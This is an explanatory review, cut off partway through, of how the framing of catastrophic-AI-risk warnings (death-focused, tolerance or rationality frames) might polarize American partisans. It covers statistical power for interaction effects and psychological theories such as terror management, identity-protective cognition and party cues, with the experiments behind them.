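# How the framing of warnings affects polarization about catastrophic AI risk

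## What framing and polarization mean, and how a divisive message is detected

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes mass death or even human extinction, or a lasting loss of human control. AI researchers, company executives and campaigners have publicly warned about it, often to win support for safety research or regulation. A warning may persuade most of the people who hear it. It may also persuade one political camp and have no effect on the other, or even push the other away, and then AI risk becomes another subject on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. The main questions are whether the framing of a warning affects which of these happens, and whether appeals to tolerance or rational thinking in particular make people less defensive. Most of the evidence is American, so the groups compared are usually supporters of the two American parties.

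### Framing, polarization and defensiveness

Framing means presenting the same issue so that some considerations stand out over others. Suppose a campaign group wants to tell people that advanced AI could escape human control and kill most people on Earth. It might write:

> Advanced AI could escape human control and kill most people on Earth. You, your children and everyone you know could die.

Or it might write:

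> Advanced AI could escape human control and kill most people on Earth. Americans disagree about how likely this is, and people on every side deserve a fair hearing.

The claim about AI is the same in both. The line about children draws attention to the reader's own death. The line about a fair hearing makes the message a *tolerance frame*, meaning wording or a task that brings the value of tolerance to mind. If the closing line instead asked readers to set aside their first reaction and go through the evidence step by step, the message would be a *rationality frame*. Real campaigns rarely keep the claim the same across messages. When one leaflet is about extinction and another is about lost jobs, people may respond differently because of the facts presented rather than the frame.

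Polarization has two meanings. *Issue polarization* is the distance between groups' views on a question. If 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans say that AI risk concerns them, issue polarization on that question is ten percentage points. *Affective polarization* is dislike of the other party's supporters, regardless of how far apart the parties are on issues. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual measure, in which respondents rate both parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and the researcher subtracts the rating of the other party from the rating of the respondent's own. In the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, the average difference rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, mainly because people rated the other party more coldly. The average difference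 was 46.87 among the 1,800 American respondents in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), but that is a different sample, so the figure does not extend the trend.

Issue polarization and affective polarization can change separately. Iyengar and colleagues point out that dislike can grow in some settings while disagreement on policy shrinks. An AI warning could therefore widen the gap in concern without making anyone think worse of the other party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) measures affective polarization and a third quantity, the distance that people *believe* lies between the parties. Below, "polarization" alone means issue polarization.

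A *defensive response* is rejecting or avoiding a message because it threatens one's identity, worldview or peace of mind. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues from general psychology that extinction warnings invite this response, since people tend to avoid reminders of their own mortality and to defend themselves against the anxiety such reminders cause. Defensiveness is hard to measure because someone unmoved by a warning may be defending herself, or she may have considered the argument and found it weak. Her answer to a question about concern will look the same either way, so a researcher who wants to establish defensiveness has to measure something besides disagreement.

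### Telling persuasion from polarization

People who have already come across warnings about AI differ from people who have not. They may be younger, better educated or more worried to begin with, and a simple comparison would mix those differences with the effect of the warnings. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning some respondents to see a warning and others to see none (the control group), then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment spreads age, education and earlier worry roughly evenly across the groups. If the answers then differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the warning.

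However, researchers cannot randomly assign people to a party. An experiment can show that a warning works better on Democrats than on Republicans, but that result alone doesn't establish that party loyalty is the reason, because Democrats and Republicans also differ in age, religion and where they live.

In an invented example, 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans who see no warning are concerned about catastrophic AI risk. Researchers then test three warnings, each on a new random group.

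| What respondents see | Democrats concerned | Republicans concerned | Effect on Democrats | Effect on Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60% | 50% | | | 10 points |
| Warning that persuades both parties | 70% | 60% | +10 | +10 | 10 points |
| Warning that polarizes without backfire | 72% | 54% | +12 | +4 | 18 points |
| Warning that backfires among Republicans | 72% | 45% | +12 | −5 | 27 points |

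The *polarizing effect* of a message is the amount by which it widens the gap between two groups, which equals the difference between its effects on them. The 70/60 warning has a polarizing effect of zero because the parties were ten points apart both before and after reading it, though somebody who looked only at their answers afterwards might call it divisive. The 72/54 warning has a polarizing effect of eight points (12 minus 4), but it raised concern in both parties, so a campaigner might still choose it. The 72/45 warning has a polarizing effect of 17 points and moved Republicans away from the view it was meant to promote, which is called *backfire*. If the sample is half Democrats and half Republicans, concern still rises by 3.5 points on average, so the warning would look like a modest success in a report that gave only the overall result.

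Which party moves more also matters. If the effects had been +4 among Democrats and +12 among Republicans, the parties would have ended at 64% and 62%, and the same eight-point difference between effects would have nearly closed the gap. Sometimes a gap narrows because the more concerned group is already near the top of the scale and has little room to rise. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, found signs of such ceiling effects when they tested eleven climate messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries, where average belief in climate change was already 85.7 on a scale of 0 to 100.

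Researchers do not always distinguish polarization from backfire. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study, gives rising political polarization as an example of a climate message backfiring, and the 72/54 warning shows why that usage is too loose. Backfire is the stronger claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. In 2005 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that correcting the belief that weapons of mass destruction had turned up in Iraq made conservatives hold it more firmly. When they tried again in 2006, the correction worked as intended. *Processing political misinformation*, which recounts this history, looked for the same effect in two further experiments and found none. Poor measurement may explain some findings of backfire. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* used several questions for each outcome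 because earlier work had linked apparent backfire to unreliable single questions. This evidence comes from corrections of false beliefs rather than warnings about a future danger, but it is a reason to ask for good evidence before accepting that a warning has backfired.

### Why a difference between parties is hard to detect

Every survey estimate misses the truth by some amount, simply because the researchers happened to draw these respondents and not others. The *standard error* is the typical size of that miss. Take *N* respondents, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, with half of each party seeing the warning, and write σ for the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. The overall effect is a difference between two averages, each from *N*/2 people:

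standard error of the overall effect = √(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

The difference between the parties' effects involves four averages, each from only *N*/4 people:

standard error of the difference = √(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

So the difference has twice the standard error of the overall effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman sets out this arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), where "interaction" means a difference between effects. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times the sample, and detecting one half that size takes about sixteen times. Half the size is Gelman's working assumption for typical cases, and some differences are larger. If a message moves one party by 40 points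 and the other not at all, the difference is twice the overall effect, and the original sample is large enough.

Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result, meaning one that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. This requires the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is fairly evenly split, σ is about 50 percentage points. The 72/54 warning in the invented example has an overall effect of eight points, which takes about 1,225 respondents to detect. Its polarizing effect is also eight points but takes about 4,900 respondents to detect. A polarizing effect of four points would take about 19,600, more than most researchers can afford to survey.

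The 72/45 warning has a 17-point polarizing effect, which is large enough to detect with about 1,100 respondents. Confirming the backfire, a five-point fall among Republicans, would take about 3,100 Republicans, or 6,200 respondents in all. A study can therefore provide good evidence that a message polarizes but leave real doubt about whether it backfired on anyone.

The same calculations apply when comparing frames. To learn whether a tolerance frame divides people less than a frame about death, researchers can show each version to half of each party and compare how much the change in wording shifts each party's responses. This is again a difference between two effects, and it may well be small because the two versions share most of their text.

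Showing that a message divides the parties requires testing whether its effects on them differ. A significant effect among Democrats and a nonsignificant one among Republicans is not enough. Suppose the effects are eight points and seven points, each with a standard error of four. The first just passes the usual threshold for significance and the second just misses it, though they differ by only one point. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, suggests that relying on such comparisons may be one of the main reasons why so many small studies appear to find interactions. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) avoids this mistake. It tested whether telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party weakened its ability to persuade them. The effect was numerically larger among Democrats, but the difference between the parties was not significant (p =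 0.40, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 40% of the time). *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* calls for more caution. It reports a "pronounced partisan asymmetry" because two of its conversation conditions had significant effects among Democrats and only one did among Republicans, but that pattern alone does not show whether the parties' effects differ.

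A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. If the study with 1,225 respondents estimated both effects of the 72/54 warning exactly right, the interval would run from about 2 to 14 points for the overall effect and from about −3 to 19 for the polarizing effect, so the study could not rule out that the warning had no polarizing effect. *Hedges' g* is a difference between groups measured in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples, which allows comparison between studies that used different scales. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a five-point difference is a g of about 0.2.

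*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. It matters here because survey respondents can be divided into groups in many ways. Data Colada imagines a researcher who gets disappointing results, then splits the sample by father's age and finds a significant one. *Publication bias* is the overstatement of effects that arises when significant results are published more often than null ones. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference half as large, and that when it does detect one, it overstates the difference more than threefold on average. In the example, a true polarizing effect of four points would be published as about fourteen.

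### Belief, policy support and action

The example so far has used one question, about concern, but studies of warnings measure at least three things: belief in the risk, support for a policy, and willingness to act. A person may believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and still oppose a licensing law because she distrusts the agency that would run it. Her neighbour may think talk of extinction is silly but support the law because he worries about his job. Perhaps neither will ever act on their views, for example by writing to a member of Congress. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for groups working on existential risks, says that a goal such as "inform people about AI risk" is too broad because it does not identify an audience or anything for that audience to do.

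The AI risk scale in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* averages agreement with four statements, about job losses, losing control over our lives, military escalation and existential threats to humanity. Respondents scored 5.15 out of 7, which is a high level of worry about AI, but the average doesn't show how many of them believe in a catastrophe.

In the climate experiment in 63 countries, the size of the divide between liberals and conservatives depended on which outcome was measured. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, analyzed 51,224 of its participants, from 60 countries, by ideology. In the control group, the more liberal half of each country averaged 80.7 out of 100 on belief in climate change and the more conservative half 74.2. The gap was smaller on support for climate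 policies, with averages of 70.5 and 67.1. The researchers also offered everyone a tedious screening task of up to eight pages and paid for a real tree for each page completed. Liberals earned 5.02 trees on average and conservatives 5.09. A study that measured only tree planting would therefore have missed the divide in belief.

The same message could also affect different outcomes differently. One of the eleven presented facts about climate impacts in a "doom and gloom" style, which makes it the most similar to an extinction warning. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that it raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other message, but reduced the number of trees they planted. The drop in planting may be partly because the task came at the end of the survey. The messages that reduced planting took the longest to get through,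 and some participants had probably run out of time. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues detected no effect of the gloomy message on belief in either ideological group, but found that it reduced policy support among conservatives.

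## Theories of why a warning might divide its audience

Four kinds of theory could explain why a frightening message loses support on one side of politics. According to a fifth, this seldom happens, because people whose views start far apart usually respond to the same argument in the same way. Psychologists and political scientists developed all of these theories for other subjects, so each prediction about AI below is an inference from the theory.

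### Terror management theory

The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon based terror management theory on the writings of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues (1990), in *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II*, set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. People are intelligent enough to know that they will die, and this knowledge could paralyze them with fear.
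2. Culture keeps the fear in check. It gives people an orderly, meaningful picture of the world and the hope that, if they live up to its standards, they will live on, either literally (in heaven, say) or symbolically (through their children, their nation or their work).
3. Nobody can prove that such a picture is true, so people depend on others to agree with it. Agreement strengthens their faith in it and disagreement weakens it.
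4. A reminder of death should therefore make people fonder of those who share their worldview and more hostile to those who threaten it.

In one of the 1990 experiments, 46 Christian students rated the likeability and ability of two strangers, one Christian and one Jewish. Half of the students had first written about what would happen to them as they died and how the thought made them feel, the standard way to produce *mortality salience*, or awareness of one's own death. Students who skipped the writing task gave the Christian 27.7 points and the Jewish stranger 28.9, while those who did it gave 30.3 and 26.5. Psychologists use the term *worldview defense* for this tendency to respond to a threat by rating people who support one's culture higher and people who criticize it lower. The experiment had only about two dozen students per group, a very small sample, and several later attempts to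 reproduce worldview defense have failed.

According to *A dual-process model of defense against conscious and unconscious death-related thoughts* (1999), people who are consciously thinking about death push the thought away or tell themselves that death is a distant problem. These are *proximal* defenses. Worldview defense is *distal*, meaning that it begins once death has left their attention but still comes easily to mind. In the experiments in *Subliminal Exposure to Death-Related Stimuli Increases Defense of the Cultural Worldview*, even reminders of death shown too briefly to notice made people harsher towards those who challenged their worldview, which supports the idea that this defense needs no conscious thought.

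Suppose a Republican reads the leaflet saying that AI could kill her and her children. On this theory, she would first tell herself that AI won't get that far in her lifetime. In a survey, that would look like an ordinary disagreement about how fast the technology is advancing. Some minutes later, when she is no longer thinking about the leaflet, she would feel more favorable towards people who share her outlook and more hostile towards people who attack it. If she already sees AI campaigners as opponents of what she values, she would dismiss them more firmly than before. A reader who identifies with the campaigners would support them more strongly, so the warning would deepen whatever division already existed.

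The 1990 experiments measured liking for people, so the theory most directly predicts affective polarization. It predicts a wider gap in beliefs about AI only if views on AI have become part of people's worldviews. It is also unclear whether a warning of extinction works like an ordinary reminder of death. People might defend their worldviews more strongly, because extinction would also destroy the children, nations and works through which they hope to live on. System justification theory, a rival account of how people respond to threats, predicts that people of all parties will defend existing social arrangements. An AI warning might then move both parties in the same direction, though it is hard to say which, because the existing arrangement could be leaving AI companies alone or protecting jobs from them.

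The case for a tolerance frame comes from a reply to a criticism of terror management theory. Death reminders made people more helpful and forgiving in some experiments and more aggressive and punitive in others, and critics complained that the theory could accommodate any result. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the reply, which is that a worldview contains many values, some of them conflicting, and people defend whichever is most on their minds. If a reader has patriotism in mind, a death reminder should turn her against a critic of America. If she has tolerance in mind, it should make her more willing to hear the critic out, because that is how she lives up to her culture's standards. Evidence that death reminders push people away from the value on their minds would count against this version of the theory.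 *Terror management and tolerance* (1992) found that thinking about death did not turn people against a critic of the United States when they had tolerance in mind. However, Schindler and colleagues found that correcting for publication bias shrinks such effects, in several cases to nonsignificance.

An AI leaflet can work this way only if the reader already values tolerance and still has it in mind when worldview defense begins, which may be after she has put the leaflet down. The dual-process model also gives a reason to try a rationality frame. In this model, worldview defense is intuitive and not logically connected to the problem of death, so a reader who keeps thinking analytically may be less likely to engage in it.

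### Identity-protective cognition

The legal scholar Dan Kahan attributes division to people's need to keep their place in a group. Through *identity-protective cognition*, they judge evidence by whether accepting it would set them apart from their group. Kahan (2016) writes in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* that this process starts when a position on a factual question becomes a badge of membership. In America, for example, accepting that humans are warming the planet marks a person as a liberal. Her opinion has practically no effect on the climate, since she is one voter and consumer among millions, but it may greatly affect how her friends and colleagues treat her. So without being aware of it, she accepts evidence that fits her group's position and finds fault with evidence that doesn't. Kahan (2016) argues in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part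 2* that this is rational for each individual but disastrous for a democracy, because opposing groups then fail to agree on dangers that threaten them all.

Kahan states the difference from unbiased reasoning with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader puts the odds of an AI catastrophe at 1 to 9, which is 10%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 should move her to 3 to 9, which is 25%. An identity-protective reader bases the likelihood ratio on her group's views. If her friends dismiss AI risk, she treats the evidence as worthless (a ratio of 1) and stays at 10%.

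In one experiment, Kahan and two colleagues showed members of the public a scientist with excellent credentials and asked whether he was an expert on global warming, nuclear waste or gun control. Half the participants learned that he considered the risk high, and half that he considered it low. They tended to call him an expert when his position was the usual one among people who shared their cultural outlook. In another experiment, which varied the proposed remedy, people who favor free markets rated evidence of global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technological fix that might make limits on emissions unnecessary. People suspicious of markets found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about stricter emission limits.

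An AI warning should therefore divide people according to who gives it and what policies they think it will lead to. Republicans might reject an extinction warning that ends with a call for a new federal agency, yet accept the same warning from a retired general who wants tighter security at AI companies. Removing the frightening language would make little difference if the messenger and the proposed policy stayed the same. If neither party has become identified with a position on AI risk, a warning may not divide people at all. Kahan's own work makes that last prediction less certain, since he reports that information about nanotechnology split participants along cultural lines even though few of them knew anything about the subject beforehand.

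The theory also gives a reason to worry about rationality frames. Kahan reports that people who score highest on tests of analytical thinking are the most polarized on climate change and gun control. In one of his studies, participants took such a test and then judged whether it was a good measure of open-mindedness. Some were told that people who accept human-caused climate change score higher on it, and others were told that skeptics do. Participants rated the test more highly when their own side came out ahead, and those with the highest scores showed this bias most strongly. In another study, the participants who were best with numbers read complicated data on gun laws more accurately than the rest, but only when the correct reading suited their politics. If skilled reasoners use their skill to defend their group, asking readers to think harder about a polarized question could push them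 further apart. However, these studies compare people who differ in ability, so they do not show what happens when researchers ask the same person to think more carefully.

### Just-world belief and reactance

The psychologist Melvin Lerner proposed that people need to believe the world is basically just, so that decent people who act sensibly will come to no great harm. A warning that AI could kill everyone, careful and careless alike, contradicts this belief. It is easier for a reader to decide that the warning is exaggerated than to give up the belief. Those who believe most strongly in a just world should therefore discount the warning most. Researchers have tested this prediction with dire climate messages. Ending the warning with a workable remedy should help, because the reader can then believe again that people who act well will be safe.

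Reactance, a term that Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, is the urge to win back a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. A reader of "You must demand a ban on advanced AI before it is too late" may feel that the writer is ordering her about. She may respond by looking for flaws in the argument, disliking the writer or doing the opposite of what he asks. The same facts should provoke less resistance if they are followed by "What you make of this is up to you."

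Just-world belief would produce a partisan split only if it were stronger in one party than in the other. Reactance would do so if the warning threatened a freedom that one party's supporters value, such as freedom from business regulation. A tolerance frame could also work by reducing reactance, because promising every side a fair hearing leaves the decision to the reader. A rationality frame is riskier because it tells readers to set aside their first reaction, and being told what to do can provoke reactance.

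### Party cues

A *party cue* is information about which party or politician supports a position. Most people have no time to study AI policy and take their lead from politicians they trust. If Democratic leaders repeated extinction warnings and Republican leaders mocked them, many of each party's supporters would adopt their leaders' views, including people who had never read a warning. The public could split over AI risk in this way even if nobody felt afraid, threatened or defensive.

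Cues can move two parties in opposite directions. When people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, support for it usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats (Coppock 2021, *Persuasion in Parallel*). Everyday arguments often mix cues with reasons, and one conversation can persuade, backfire and cause dislike. An earlier draft of the book (Coppock 2019) illustrates this with an invented example, in which a progressive's uncle argues for a border wall over Thanksgiving dinner. Her support for the wall drops from 2 to 1 on a 100-point scale, because she now associates it even more closely with people she disagrees with. Her support for other border security rises from 20 to 25, because some of his arguments were reasonable. Her liking for her uncle falls from 90 to 8.

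According to the party-cue account, an AI warning divides people when party leaders disagree about it, and the wording matters little. A tolerance or rationality frame would barely offset a hostile statement from a party's presidential candidate. This account is probably too strong. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion of Coppock's book by five other scholars, Andrew Little suggested that cues have a limited effect because hearing a party's position again adds nothing, while a new argument can still add something. Jamie Druckman pointed to experiments in which the content of a message mattered even when people knew the parties' positions.

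### Parallel updating and the backfire debate

Coppock holds that arguments and facts, unlike group cues, move almost everybody in the same direction. For example, both opponents and supporters of immigration become slightly more favorable to it after reading an argument for it. He distinguishes the strong claim that information has exactly the same effect on every group from the weak claim that it does not backfire, and he accepts that large enough experiments will sometimes show small differences between groups. He estimates that an opinion article, a video advertisement or a summary of research usually shifts opinion by about five percentage points, and that a third to a half of this effect remains after ten days.

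The evidence comes from randomized experiments on many policy questions. In his dissertation, Coppock (2016) analyzed 20 of them and found no negative effect in any subgroup that he defined by demographics or earlier attitudes. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five newspaper articles and found shifts of about half a point on a seven-point scale, which lasted at least a month. In one of the articles, the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax. It had these effects on support for the idea:

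| Sample | Effect on Republicans (standard error) | Effect on Democrats (standard error) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 860 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks | +1.13 (0.20) | +0.54 (0.15) | 0.59 |
| 518 policy professionals | +0.52 (0.25) | +0.29 (0.20) | 0.23 |

Coppock calls the effects on the two parties similar, and there is no sign of backfire. But among the online workers, the effect was 0.59 larger for Republicans, a statistically significant difference (standard error 0.25, p about 0.02). Republicans already favored a flat tax more than Democrats did, so the article widened the gap even though it persuaded both parties. Ten days later, 80% of the effect remained among Republicans and 58% among Democrats, so the increase in the gap was about the same. The article identified Paul as a Republican, so a party cue may explain part of the difference.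 Among the policy professionals, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Small differences in how far the parties move are also easy to miss. Coppock describes a message that moves Democrats by three points and Republicans by five. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a survey would need about 78,400 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting that two-point difference on an evenly split yes-or-no question. His experiments are good evidence that backfire is uncommon, but they cannot establish that the parties usually respond equally.

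Other researchers have reached the same conclusion about backfire. The effect was once a popular idea, and Mother Jones' *Here Are 5 Infuriating Examples of Facts Making People Dumber* (2014) warned readers that arguing with people online might well strengthen the beliefs they were trying to change. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2018) looked for it by testing corrections of 52 false statements on more than 10,000 people, according to Reason's *Facts Matter After All*. Their later book, which Coppock cites, covers more than fifty corrections and reports no case of backfire. Even Brendan Nyhan, who helped discover the effect in the experiments on Iraqi weapons, has since written that it does not explain why false political beliefs last (Nyhan 2024, *Uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence*).

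These findings are a problem for Kahan, because Coppock lists his theory among those that predict backfire. Kahan's 2016 essays predate Coppock's book, but they suggest a reply. Kahan argues in them that a fair test must keep the evidence the same and vary what accepting it would mean for a person's standing in her group. In one such test, participants watched a film of a protest and judged whether the demonstrators had harassed passersby. Some believed that the demonstrators opposed abortion, and others that they supported gay rights. People with opposing cultural outlooks who believed they were watching the same protest disagreed about what had happened. Coppock's experiments mostly leave out group loyalties, so they may show how people reason when nothing social is at stake. Kahan makes a related point about studies that pay participants for correct answers, since in real life people's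 friends judge them for their views on climate change and nobody pays them to be right.

*Conversation Among Critics* raised similar doubts. Eunji Kim and John Sides observed that most political messages outside experiments come with group cues. Little argued that motivated reasoning would more often weaken the effect of evidence than reverse it, so a lack of backfire would be weak evidence that people are unbiased. Sides asked whether it still counts as parallel updating if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. The flat-tax article came close to producing such a gap among the online workers.

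Unequal changes in belief don't prove bias either, as Kahan's own example shows. He imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who receive a study supporting human-caused climate change, and all six give it a likelihood ratio of 3. The Democrats' estimates of the probability that humans are responsible rise from 67%, 91% and 33% to 86%, 97% and 60%. One Republican, who was almost certain that humans are not responsible, moves only from 1% to 3%. The other two had already read the study, so they stay at 9% and 67%. The gap between the party averages grows from 38 points to about 55, though nobody treated the evidence unfairly. An AI warning could widen the gap between the parties in the same way if one party started out closer to certainty or had already heard the argument.

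### Observations that would separate the theories

Much of the existing evidence fits several of these accounts at once. The gloomy climate message that reduced conservatives' support for climate policy reminded them of disaster, implied a remedy that many of them dislike and offered little hope. Similarly, if an AI leaflet mentioned death, carried a Democratic politician's name and called for new regulation, a split among its readers would not show which feature divided them. Researchers learn more when they change one feature at a time. More than one account can also be true, for instance if arguments move both parties slightly until their leaders take opposite sides.

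| Account | What makes an AI warning divisive | Likely effect of a tolerance or rationality frame | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terror management | Thoughts of one's own death | Either could reduce hostility to opponents | After a delay, a warning about death causes no more hostility than an equally bleak one about something else |
| Identity-protective cognition | A messenger or remedy that belongs to the other side | Tolerance helps only if agreeing becomes socially safer; rationality may widen the gap | People rate the same evidence equally whoever presents it and whatever remedy follows |
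| Just-world belief and reactance | Hopeless or commanding language | Tolerance may help by leaving the choice to the reader; rationality may sound like an order | Adding a workable remedy or removing commands makes no difference |
| Party cues | Open disagreement between party leaders | Very little from either | A lasting gap opens while leaders agree or stay silent |
| Parallel updating | Group cues attached to the warning; the arguments themselves seldom divide | Very little effect on the gap from either | Warnings without group cues repeatedly raise concern in one party and lower it in the other |

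## Laboratory experiments on tolerance and rational thinking after reminders of death

Terror management theory predicts that tolerance and careful thinking make people less hostile after a reminder of death. Psychologists have tested this by reminding a random half of their participants of death and then asking everyone to judge a person, a policy or a request for help. These experiments are the most direct evidence that tolerance or rationality frames reduce defensiveness. However, they can show that a frame reduces hostility after death reminders only if the reminders cause that hostility, and several later studies failed to find this effect.

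### The 1992 experiments on tolerance

Jeff Greenberg and four colleagues reported two experiments in *Terror management and tolerance*. In the first, liberal and conservative participants thought about either their own death or a neutral topic, then evaluated two people, one liberal and one conservative. The researchers reasoned that liberals value tolerance more than conservatives do. They therefore predicted that thinking about death would make conservatives dislike the liberal more and make liberals dislike the conservative less. They reported that the ratings matched this prediction.

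Nail and McGregor (2009), in *Conservative Shift among Liberals and Conservatives Following 9/11/01*, describe the result more cautiously. Conservatives became significantly harsher on the liberal relative to the fellow conservative. Liberals became slightly kinder to the conservative, but that change was not statistically significant, so chance could explain the apparent increase in tolerance.

The trend also has another possible explanation. John Jost and three colleagues had proposed that threats draw everyone towards conservative views, because conservatism offers a stable and clear-cut picture of the world. A liberal who warms to a conservative after thinking about death might be moving to the right, and tolerance might have nothing to do with it. Nail and McGregor had some data that could help to separate the two accounts. For a different project, they had surveyed 70 adults in the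 autumn of 2000 and another 69 in the autumn of 2001, one to two months after the September 11 attacks. Attitudes ran from −5 (liberal) to +5 (conservative):

| | Autumn 2000 | Autumn 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −2.02 | −1.21 | +0.81 |
| Moderates | −0.25 | 0.65 | +0.90 |
| Conservatives | 1.45 | 2.69 | +1.24 |

All three groups were further to the right after the attacks, whereas terror management theory predicts that liberals would move left. The sizes of the shifts did not differ significantly, though a sample of 139 could have detected only a very large difference. Most of the change came from two of the eight questions, about George W. Bush and military spending, so people may simply have rallied behind the president when the country was attacked. The two surveys also reached different people, and exposure to the attacks could not be randomly assigned. Still, the results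 suggest that a threat may move liberals and conservatives in the same direction.

Another difficulty with the first experiment is that liberals differ from conservatives in much more than tolerance. In the second experiment, Greenberg's team avoided this problem by deciding at random who would have tolerance in mind:

1. The researchers primed the value of tolerance (brought it to mind) for half of the participants.
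2. Some participants in each half then received a reminder of death, and the others did not.
3. After a short unrelated task, everyone evaluated a person who had criticized the United States.

The death reminder did not turn participants against the critic if they had been primed with tolerance. Showing that the prime mattered requires comparing the reminder's effect with and without it. Schindler and colleagues later made this comparison and found a significant difference. But the experiment had only 50 participants, about a dozen in each of the four groups, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from barely above zero to an effect larger than almost any in social psychology.

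### Pacifism, helping and security

The tolerance result fits a broader idea from research on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues. They proposed that a social norm guides a person's behavior only while the person is paying attention to it. In one experiment, people walked through a parking area that was either clean or already littered, and some saw a stranger drop a flier. This drew their attention to whatever norm the place suggested, so it widened the difference in littering between the two places.

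Jonas, Martens and colleagues (2008), in *Focus Theory of Normative Conduct and Terror Management Theory*, combined this idea with death reminders in four experiments, each with 66 to 77 European participants. In one, a death reminder made people more pacifist only if they had done a word-search puzzle containing words related to pacifism. In another, the researchers first brought either selfish or helpful norms to participants' minds, and after a death reminder, participants' attitudes towards helping children shifted towards the norm they had been given. In a third, a prime about helping made people more helpful when combined with a death reminder.

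In the remaining experiment, participants set bail for a woman arrested for illegal prostitution. Thinking about death made them set a higher bail if they had words about conservatism and security in mind, but words about benevolence counteracted this effect. A leaflet on AI extinction that also mentions foreign enemies and national security might therefore provoke the harsher response, even if it ends with a line about giving everyone a fair hearing. Nobody in these experiments received two conflicting primes with the death reminder, so the results don't show which prime would have the stronger effect.

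Schindler and colleagues calculated that the difference the prime made was statistically significant in the experiments on pacifism and on helping children, but not in the other two. The two nonsignificant results are hardly surprising with about 17 to 19 people per group, but they make the four experiments weaker evidence together than they seem in a summary that reports four successes.

### Rational thinking while considering death

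A rationality frame might stop the defensive reaction from starting by encouraging analytical thinking, whereas a tolerance frame leaves the reaction in place and gives it a better target. Simon, Greenberg and colleagues (1997), in *Terror Management and Cognitive-Experiential Self-Theory*, tested this idea using a theory that people process information in two ways. They use an *experiential* mode when they go by intuition and feeling, and a *rational* mode when they reason deliberately and look for evidence.

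In three experiments, a death reminder increased worldview defense among participants in the experiential mode but not among those in the rational mode. A fourth experiment tested a possible reason by measuring how easily thoughts of death came to mind. Researchers often measure this with incomplete words. Someone with death close to mind is more likely to complete COFF_ _ as "coffin" than as "coffee". Simon and colleagues found that thoughts of death came to mind more easily after a delay, but only in the experiential mode. If that is right, participants in the rational mode had no added hostility to suppress, because the thought of death had not stayed with them in the way that produces it.

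Simon and colleagues concluded that the important factor is people's mode of thinking while they consider their mortality. On these findings, a campaigner would do better to open a leaflet with the request to reason carefully, because a request made only in the closing line comes too late. For tolerance, the order seems not to matter. Schindler and colleagues found practically the same average effect whether researchers reminded people of death before or after bringing a norm to mind.

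If both accounts are correct, using the two frames together might also be pointless, because the tolerance frame works by redirecting a defensive reaction that the rationality frame prevents. This is an inference from the theory, and it would be easy to test by giving some participants one frame, some the other and some both.

Campaigners have reasons to hesitate before relying on this research. The experiments come from one paper, whose authors include the three originators of terror management theory, and they date from long before preregistration became common in psychology. They also don't address Kahan's concern that skilled reasoners use their skill to defend their group's position. Simon and colleagues tested whether thinking about death makes people defend their worldview, while Kahan tested how people judge evidence on a question that already divides the parties. An appeal to careful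 reasoning might make readers less hostile to AI campaigners but also help them find better objections to the campaigners' claims.

### What 61 experiments show together

The meta-analysis by Schindler and colleagues covers only experiments that varied both death reminders and a norm or value, so it excludes the rational-mode experiments. For the experiments it does cover, it gives a much better picture than any single one can. The team screened 2,323 records and included 61 experiments, 12 of them unpublished, with 8,195 participants in total. Three experiments contributed two comparisons each, which brought the number of effect sizes to 64. The values studied included tolerance, honesty, generosity, fairness and protecting the environment, as well as less prosocial ones such as competition.

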